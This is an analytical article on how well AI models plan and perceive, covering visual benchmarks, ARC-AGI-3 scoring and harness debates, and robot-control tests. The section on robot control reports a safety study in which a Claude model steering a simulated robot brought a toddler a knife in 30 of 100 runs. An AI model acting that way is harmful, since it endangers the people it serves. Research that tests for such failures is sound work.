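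Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most informative case. It solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it in writing, but only 5 of 50 rearrangement problems that used images of a simulated home, though none of the 50 needed more than ten steps. It had less room for reasoning in the image test (16,384 tokens instead of 65,536), and the required answer format may have lowered its score. Still, it more likely failed because it misread the starting and target arrangements in the images than because it couldn't search for a plan, since it could rearrange hundreds of blocks when the problems were written out.

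Feng and colleagues' error analysis also supports this. Qwen3.8-Max, the best model, scored 38 percent at counting objects across images, partly because it treated two objects with similar surroundings as one. Adding four misleading views to the one that held the answer lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family, from 90.9 to 68.2 percent, and that of a 2-billion-weight model from 93.2 to 22.7 percent.

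### Seeing or planning

A single score can't separate errors in reading a situation from errors in choosing the next step. Suppose one model reads the situation correctly 80 percent of the time and then chooses well 90 percent of the time, while another reads it correctly 90 percent of the time and then chooses well 80 percent of the time. If a model that misreads the situation still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option, the first model scores 77 percent and the second 74.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra's 75.9 percent lies between them, so it could come from a model that mainly needs better perception or from one that mainly needs better planning. Experiments that control what a model sees and what it knows can distinguish these cases, and a few studies have partly done so.

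One approach is to ask models for both the whole plan and the next step on the same recordings. *ACE-Brain-0.7* does this with RoboBench, a benchmark of questions about recorded robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5 for breaking the task into steps and 34.7 for naming the next step, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 and 39.0. So both models know fairly well how such tasks go, but often can't tell from the images where in the task the robot is. The answer key may also lower the next-step scores, because it follows the way annotators divided the recordings. The ACE-Brain-0.7 model, which had trained on similar annotations, scored 52.1 for the next step.

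The developers then gave Qwen3.5-9B the correct plan as a numbered list, so it only had to say which step came next. It was right 18.4 percent of the time, less than the 33.4 percent it would have scored by always naming the most common number. This model's trouble wasn't a missing plan, although the result doesn't show that the same is true of GPT-6 Astra.

Another approach is to test seeing with almost no planning. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image, in 136 groups of four close variants. A typical question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the top five answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. They also calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure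 the top five averaged 85.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0 percent, down from 91.2 percent on a single try.

If the top models' errors were spread evenly at random, the models would give 16 correct answers in a row even less often, about 60 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). Instead, their errors cluster on particular prompts, which a model tends to get wrong repeatedly. A planner will therefore often fail to correct a mistake by looking at the same scene again.

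Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on this exam. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting (23 percent). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one, working separately, put the share for perception at 72 percent. The figure can't be generalized to all AI errors, because more than half of the prompts contain images and the researchers selected prompts that earlier models had failed. It can't be applied to planning failures either, because none of the 20 categories is planning. The exam does show that models misread simple images even when there is nothing to plan.

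People did best on the candidate questions about images (84 percent) and worst on those about mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 percent), while the models did worst on images. Comparing people's and models' average scores on a visual planning task can hide this difference. A model that is worse at interpreting images might match the human score through better reasoning, but it would fail on different tasks than people do.

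*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested vision alone with 2,876 questions that three annotators had all answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6 percent, even with three tries at each question. The top score on counting was 27.5 percent. The researchers had removed the questions that models found easy, so these scores understate how well models see in general. But they do show that there are many simple visual facts that the leading model on EgoPlan-Bench can't reliably pick up.

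Another clue is that letting a model think for longer improves its planning much more than its vision. When Feng and colleagues compared ten models with their reasoning mode on and off, reasoning added an average of 31.1 points on multi-step planning and 15.2 on spatial cognition. In *Humanity's First Exam*, cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its score by 42.4 points on mathematics and procedures but only 3.1 on vision, by the stricter measure that requires 16 correct answers.

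Longer reasoning can even build on a mistake. In one of the mirror problems in *Plan-Bench*, Qwen3.8-Max had to find the way to a paper towel dispenser that was visible both directly and in a mirror. It recognized that the two looked alike, concluded that there must be two dispensers, and inferred that the target dispenser was behind the camera.

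## Planning in unfamiliar environments without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 simple video games, gives models each scene as a table of numbers, so a model can't mistake a reflection for a second object. The games are hard because nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent under two sets of conditions, which differed mainly in whether the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

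### A maze with guards

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to develop AI benchmarks. One of the public games has only the code name tu93, because a descriptive name would give players a hint. Players have to discover for themselves that it is a nine-level maze with guards and moving patrols. They see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which a model receives as colour numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists the possible actions as five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell, though some games allow only a few of these. The grid changes only when the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly.

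The designers wanted to test four abilities. Exploration in tu93 might mean pressing each key to see what moves. Modelling means working out what the walls, guards and patrols do, well enough to predict the next screen. Goal-setting means deciding what would complete the level, since the game never states the goal. Planning and execution means finding a safe route and changing it if a patrol turns up somewhere unexpected.

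In classical planning terms, the player starts without the domain or the goal and has to find both by experiment. The games are otherwise simpler than everyday life, because the same action in the same state always has the same effect and every level has a fixed goal. The designers also excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help little. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

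A single score for all four abilities can't isolate planning, just as a single score on video questions can't separate planning from seeing. A player who plans flawlessly but explores badly can complete as many levels as one who is fairly good at all four. A system can also make some progress with very little planning. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small network that had learned to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels by trying those actions.

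*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) argues that efficient play doesn't reveal what a system has learned or whether it revised a mistaken idea. The paper proposes changing one thing at a time and observing the response. In tu93, an experimenter could recolour the maze, which should make no difference, and then change how the patrols move, which should change the player's route. The experimenter could isolate planning by explaining all the rules and the goal in advance. ARC Prize already estimates the fewest actions that a person who fully understood a game would need. The difference between that number and the number in the best first attempt is roughly how many actions people use to learn the rules, and the same comparison would be informative for models.

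### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. If h is the baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 percent, for that level. With 20 actions it would score 25 percent. Squaring the ratio discourages trying everything until something works. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time and simulate any number of routes internally without losing points. In the official tests, ARC Prize ends a level once the model has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level a model completes scores at least 4 percent.

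A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The game tu93 has nine levels, so the weights add up to 45. The first level is worth 1/45 of the score (2 percent) and the ninth is worth 9/45 (20 percent). A level the model fails scores zero. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

A model that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100 percent for a level, which makes up for a poor result elsewhere in the same game. How much more is unclear. The formula in the April paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132 percent. The paper's own explanation gives 115 percent, and so does the current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Suppose a model earns the maximum on the first eight levels of tu93 and needs twice the baseline on the ninth. With a cap of 115 percent it scores

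(36 × 1.15 + 9 × 0.25) / 45 = 0.97

or 97 percent, while the formula in the paper would take it above 100. A game can't score more than the weighted share of levels completed, though, so the model would get exactly 100 percent.

Models that perform very differently can get nearly the same score. A model that completed every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 percent. In a nine-level game, a model that matched the baseline on the first seven levels and failed the last two would score 62 percent.

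### The people behind the 100 percent

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco without selecting them for any skill. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and the technical paper reports 486. Participants earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Each person saw a game only once, without instructions, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this rule.

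It is a lenient rule. If only one person in five is able to finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

Even a game that one person in ten can finish has a 26 percent chance of passing. Designers could also revise a game that failed and test it again.

ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games. They vary widely:

| Game | Levels | Players | Players who finished |
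|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| ft09 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 |
| g50t | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| **All 25 games** | | **342** | **145** |

Only 42 percent of the attempts ended with a finished game, a figure that reflects people's patience as well as their ability. In 15 of the 25 games, most of the people who tried did not finish. Some came close, as in bp35, where at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels. Others seem to have lost interest, since unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, well short of the limit. That median covers all the tests, including those of games that ARC Prize later rejected.

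The average person would also score well below 100 percent. ARC Prize lists how far every player got in the five public games that exactly ten people tried. In ft09, four players completed all six levels, and the others completed three, two, two, one, none and none. Even if all ten had played with perfect efficiency, the level weights would have limited their average score to 46 percent. Across the five games, the limit is 67 percent. The true average must be lower, because many players who complete a level need more actions than the baseline.

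A score of 100 percent thus represents the efficiency of the people who succeeded, and no single person has to achieve it in every game. Until April 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck, since in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the shortest solution impossible. It changed the baseline to the median action count of the players who completed the level, and raised the cap for a level from 100 to 115 percent. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player 12, a model that took 12 would score 44 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one.

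The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. One reason may be that the median player is often still the second-best. With an even number of players, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so if two or three people complete a level, the baseline is the second-best of them. Two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public games.

momom2, writing on an online forum, called the contrast between 100 percent for humans and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to get the result. The criticism of the human figure is fair, because the average person's score was never 100 percent. But the scoring can't explain away the low scores of the models. Under the April rules a completed level earns at least 4 percent of its weight, so a model that scores 0.5 percent has completed levels with at most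 an eighth of the total weight. People got much further than that.

### From under 1 percent to 99.9

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and Grok 4.20 at 0.10. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more written planning problems than the best conventional planner. It could find plans hundreds of steps long when it had the rules, but made almost no progress when it had to discover them.

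By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra in two harnesses. The "standard" harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own tools for managing a long conversation. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that it doesn't publish:

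| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Differences of a point or two in the last column may be chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be chance. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra did better than the typical successful player, and most people didn't finish most of the public games. A multimodal model in this harness has therefore reached human level at games of this kind, though it received them as numbers and did not have to interpret a picture.

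People still cost less than AI. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games that ARC Prize reserves for testing commercial models. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

Newer models have repeated the result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness, at 81.2 percent.

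### The rules Astra wrote for itself

In the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it in its notes to record where things were, how they worked and what to do next. In a game called s5i5, the player clicks on controls to change the length and direction of coloured mechanisms. One of Astra's plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which means extending the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, retracting the colour-10 mechanism to length 2 and then shortening the colour-8 mechanism to length 1. Astra also listed the grid position of each control so that it could turn the plan into clicks. In a game called wa30, it noted "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

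These notes describe the current state, the available actions and their effects, which make up much of a classical planning problem. Astra had turned an unfamiliar game into the kind of problem that models could already solve when people wrote out the rules. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected even models that could finish a game to need much more exploration than people. This finding and Gemini 3.1 Pro's strong results on written problems suggest that the low scores in March came mostly from failing to work out or remember the rules, and less from an inability to plan with them.

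ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It later added one for fighting and one to predict the patrols' movements, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is close to how an engineer would build a planner for the game. The human players could not run code and had no notepad, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

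By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had built the same approach into a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, up from 13.33 percent in the official test, with no change to its weights. The increase is somewhat inflated because the researchers used a higher reasoning effort to rerun games with scores below 80 and kept the better result, while people had only one attempt.

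### Is memory part of the model?

In March, ARC Prize's policy was to use no harness on the official leaderboard. Models received a short prompt containing an instruction to win and the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The foundation reasoned that a truly general system would not need outside help designed for a particular task, and that scores obtained with such help measure the intelligence of whoever designed it.

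In an experiment that supported this view, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. On a variant of the game tr87, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On bp35, the same model scored zero with and without that harness. The tr87 result shows that the model could read a game presented as numbers, and the two results together show that a harness that works very well in one game can be useless in another.

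OpenAI objected in July that the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up was holding its model back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) gives a fuller account. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past actions and short notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That is room for only about 43 full screens of 4,096 cells, even at one character per cell.

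OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. No leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82 in the official tests, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

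Chollet was fairly welcoming in his response, telling The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if the companies report the settings and the cost clearly. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both results for Astra, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes scores from either harness. The foundation says the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize doesn't say that OpenAI's objection prompted the change, but the order of events makes this likely.

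The new practice departs from the wording of the March policy but fits its purpose fairly well. The policy targeted harnesses that contain strategies for ARC-AGI-3, and the adapter contains none. OpenAI offers the same features to any developer for any task. The April paper also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of the models, as step-by-step reasoning had.

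There is a good case for counting retained reasoning as part of the model. A person playing tu93 remembers why they turned left. Applied to people, the standard harness would wipe their memory after each move and leave them only their own notes. ARC Prize's human baseline comes from people with normal memories, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison on this point. The table of Astra's scores also suggests that memory was the main obstacle. In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than with a low level of it (17.5 percent), possibly because without hidden reasoning it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

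However, outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. Adapters also differ between companies, which makes their models harder to compare. And deciding what to write down is itself a useful skill. Astra could write any notes it liked in the standard harness, but evidently it often left out something it needed later. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions.

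In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. She also criticises a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, since the two scores come from different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the headline goes too far. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, 55 points more than Sol, without the adapter. With OpenAI's similar settings, Sol had reached only 38.3 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent took both a better model and a better memory.

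The last of these comparisons is loose because Sol's 38.3 percent is for the public games and Astra's 99.9 percent is for unpublished ones. It isn't clear which set is harder. The April paper describes the unpublished games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. In the official tests, Sol did better on the public games.

### How unfamiliar the games still are

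ARC-AGI-3 does not test planning in unfamiliar settings if models have already learned from similar games. The individual games in the official test are new to the models, but the type of game may not be. Since the launch, people and AI systems have played the public games about a million times, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. ARC Prize believes something similar happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. In a test on one of them, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the benchmark. There is no comparable evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3.

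Systems built specially for the benchmark show how far such preparation can go. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the annual ARC-AGI-3 competition. It used an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files, so it can still use them when its earlier conversation no longer fits in memory. For one submission, Frieder also trained the model by reinforcement learning on recordings of agents at work, though not on the test games. The official winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent on a separate set of games. Both scores are in the same range as those of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness,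 but the games and conditions differ. ARC Prize also excludes specialised systems of this kind from its comparison of general models.

The leading models score at or near 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapter, so the benchmark can no longer rank them under those conditions. ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, solving its tasks will require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

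## Plans that a robot has to carry out

In ARC-AGI-3, a key press has the same effect every time, so a player who has found a good route only has to follow it. A robot can choose the right action and still fail if the cup slips or the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left. In tests from autumn 2026, leading models steered a humanoid around packages and played melodies on a toy piano, but they could hardly get a dish into a dishwasher. Such failures count against the claim of human-level planning only if the plan was wrong, not just the movement.

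### Connecting a model to a robot

In one common arrangement, a multimodal model looks at the camera image and names a subtask, and a separate controller turns the subtask into movements. *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this arrangement to searching buildings. The multimodal model might name a subtask such as searching the kitchen counters for a coffee maker, and a model trained for navigation steers the robot there. The multimodal model then receives a summary of everything the cameras saw on the way and decides where to look next. On a four-legged robot searching several real rooms, the system succeeded 78.3 percent of the time.

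In the other arrangement, a single network called a vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Some VLAs produce movements as tokens, the way a language model produces words, while others generate a continuous path for the arm. VLAs learn largely from recordings of people steering robots, and these recordings are much scarcer than text.

Many humanoids combine the two. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) describes the usual design as three layers, in which a multimodal model interprets the scene and the instruction, a VLA generates commands, and a controller coordinates the joints. HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford, leaves out the VLA and lets GPT-6 Astra call movements from a library of reusable skills. In a demonstration, a humanoid gathered bags of coffee on a kitchen counter and threw away a milk carton.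 It also fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view, using a stored image to locate it. The team sped up the video considerably because the robot was slow.

Designers can therefore choose how much of the movement to leave to the multimodal model. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models controls that ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. EmbodiedBench, a 2025 benchmark, has high-level tasks, in which a model chooses ready-made skills such as finding or picking up an object, and low-level tasks, in which it has to specify the movements itself. The models of the time did much better at choosing skills than at controlling a gripper.

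### Turning on a radio

One of the tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated everyday activities, is to turn on a radio in the living room. The robot has to go to the radio, pick it up, press its button and put it on the table. It works in a loop, and a good plan can fail at several points:

1. **Seeing.** The model has to find the radio in the camera image. If it mistakes another object for the radio, the rest of the plan is useless.
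2. **Deciding.** The model names the next subtask. If the robot is already holding the radio, this should be pressing the button.
3. **Acting.** The controller moves the arm. The finger may miss the button or push too gently.
4. **Checking.** The model looks at the new image to see whether the subtask succeeded. If it wrongly concludes that the radio is on, the robot will carefully put a silent radio on the table.

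Errors in perception can be serious even when a model knows what it ought to do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were written out. When they steered a simulated robot in the same scenarios, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results don't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

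Checking lets a robot repair a mistake instead of building on it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports an experiment on RoboColiseum, a simulated test of robot control. Normally the model is told how far each movement missed its target. Without this information, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

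### Why a record of finished steps helps

A robot holding a radio may record the same image before and after it presses the button. If the model receives only the current image, it can't determine which step comes next. Sending the model every earlier image would solve this, but the input would grow with the length of the task and slow the robot down.

Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried a short written memory instead. At step t, a high-level model H reads the task instruction l, the current observation oₜ and the previous memory mₜ₋₁. It writes a new memory mₜ and a subtask sₜ. A low-level model L then turns the subtask into a short series of movements aₜ:

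(mₜ, sₜ) = H(oₜ, mₜ₋₁, l)

aₜ = L(oₜ, sₜ)

The memory keeps details such as the radio's colour only while the robot needs them to find the radio. Once a step is finished, the high-level model shortens it to a statement in the past tense and adds the next step. It should do this only when the image shows that the step succeeded.

The researchers compared this system with π0.5, the VLA on which they had built it. For the radio task, the table shows the percentage of runs that completed each stage:

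| Stage | π0.5 | π0.5 with written memory |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the radio | 100 | 100 |
| Pick it up | 10 | 30 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 |
| Put it on the table | 10 | 20 |
| **Average** | **30** | **40** |

In one recorded run without memory, the model made a planning error. After the robot picked up the radio, the model skipped the button press and moved on to putting the radio down. With memory, the model output the right step, but the robot often failed to press the button because of poor alignment, force or timing. Even with memory, fewer runs included pressing the button than putting the radio on the table.

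These gains are small, and Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. In a task where the robot had to scan a package and put it in a bin, the average over all stages rose from 41.7 to 63.9 percent. But the entire gain came from the first three of six stages, and both systems completed the last stage in 25 percent of runs. When a real robot had to put a block on a plate, success at the final stage rose from 50 to 55 percent, or one more success in 20 trials. The researchers expected little improvement on this task because it has few steps to remember.

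Other experiments suggest that memory matters, and more so on longer tasks. In RoboColiseum, a system with its full history put a block in a box in all four layouts. Without that history, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Lei and colleagues found that the share of questions their system answered about simulated homes rose by 14.9 percentage points when it carried over what it had seen from one trip to the next. On the real four-legged robot, the system's lead over the strongest alternative grew from 10 to 45 points as the searches got longer. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 follow the same pattern, although that test didn't depend on a robot's movements.

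### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, which gives general language models control of a simulated Unitree G1. The G1 is a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models work in a harness for coding agents, so they can write and run programs that move the robot.

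For each task, a model gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time from a copy of those files. A full success earns 100 points and partial progress earns fewer. The overall score is the average of the ten task scores.

| Task | What counts as success | What the model has to work out |
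|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody | Which keys to press, in order |
| Chess | Black's checkmate is on the board and the hand is open | The mating move |
| Abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum | The sum and which beads to move |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the target shelf | How to approach, lift and carry it |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack | How to grip and place it |
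| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | Which pieces remain on the chair |
| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on the cart | When and where to fit it |
| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled | Where and how fast to pour |
| Water plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled | How to share out the water |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package | A clear route |

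GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. The scores are higher than the success counts because failed episodes can earn partial credit, and Astra's 39 failures averaged about 26 points each.

Every model succeeded in every navigation episode, so finding a route and walking it are no longer a problem in scenes like these. Most models also played the full melody on the toy piano in most episodes. The melody supplies the order of the notes, so this task mainly tests whether the model can press the right keys. The abacus task requires more thought because the model has to work out a sum and then translate it into bead movements. Astra was perfect on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks.

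Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The plan for the dishwasher is to pick up one dish, carry it over and put it in the rack. Models that can write valid plans hundreds of steps long are unlikely to have failed because they couldn't think of this one. The laundry also requires keeping track of what remains on the chair, but no model got far enough for that to matter. The models most likely failed at moving the robot's hands, or at judging from the image where the hands should go.

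The models controlled the robot themselves, through code they had practised with and could revise, so a failure of the "hands", such as a bad grip, was still the model's error, even if it wasn't an error in the order of the steps. The models could also do some precise work. Astra fitted a part onto the conveyor's cart in all ten attempts. Dishes and clothes seem to be harder because a dish is awkward to hold and cloth changes shape when the robot touches it.

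Navigation, the piano, the abacus and the conveyor account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It had none on laundry and at most five on the dishwasher, so it must have succeeded in at least 16 of its 40 episodes of chess, box carrying, pouring coffee and watering plants. In these four tasks, the final result can often show what kind of error caused a failure. In chess, a piece standing neatly on the wrong square points to a wrong decision, while the right piece lying on its side points to a clumsy movement. In the watering task, leaving no water for the last plant because the first ones got too much is a planning error, while spilling water on the floor is a pouring error.

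A box on the wrong shelf is harder to explain, because the model may have misunderstood the instruction or misjudged the height of the shelves. The coffee task requires little planning beyond the pouring itself, so most failures there probably come from control.

### Physical arms

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics, in which models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. Another test that month shows how much performance depends on the connection between model and robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control a real two-armed robot. When Astra chose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded 25 percent of the time on the simpler of two tests. When it worked from images and steered the robot directly, it succeeded 90 percent of the time on the harder test, where a classical control program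 managed 30 percent. Each attempt cost about $5, and the set-up needed adjustments because the model responds slowly.

A low score in the first arrangement can therefore result from the set of available movements or from information missing from the text. Astra could evidently choose the right object when it could see it.

Models are also improving quickly on physical robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from Ember-0, a test in which the robotics company XDOF has each model attempt 16 tasks 30 times each on a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. With 480 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gain.

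GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt in this test. Other models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 earlier valid attempts. A general model can thus handle cloth, despite the laundry results in simulation. Some Ember-0 tasks also require a little planning, such as pulling a towel to bring a soft toy within reach.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar change using the company's own index of robot benchmarks. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems designed for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. RoboColiseum's results are more mixed. The four general models in its comparison, led by Claude Opus 5.5 and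 GPT-6 Astra, beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised system called Paimon at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring.

### Household tasks that take minutes

Long household tasks have been much harder for robots than short ones. *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent vision-language-action models typically score above 80 percent on benchmarks of short tasks, while the best reported result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long household tasks, was 31.4 percent. The paper cited this figure in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its successors were released, so it may be out of date.

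A robot with a perfect plan could still do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, because small errors in movement add up. Failures on long tasks therefore don't show that a robot can't plan that far ahead. Ma and colleagues divided 10,000 demonstrations of 50 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks into 235,492 separate skills, such as putting a bag of popcorn in a microwave. Each demonstration had about 24 skills on average, and the average skill lasted 16.6 seconds. If a robot always knew the next step and carried out each skill correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would finish all 24 only 29 percent of the time (0.95²⁴). With 99 percent reliability per skill, it would finish 79 percent of the time.

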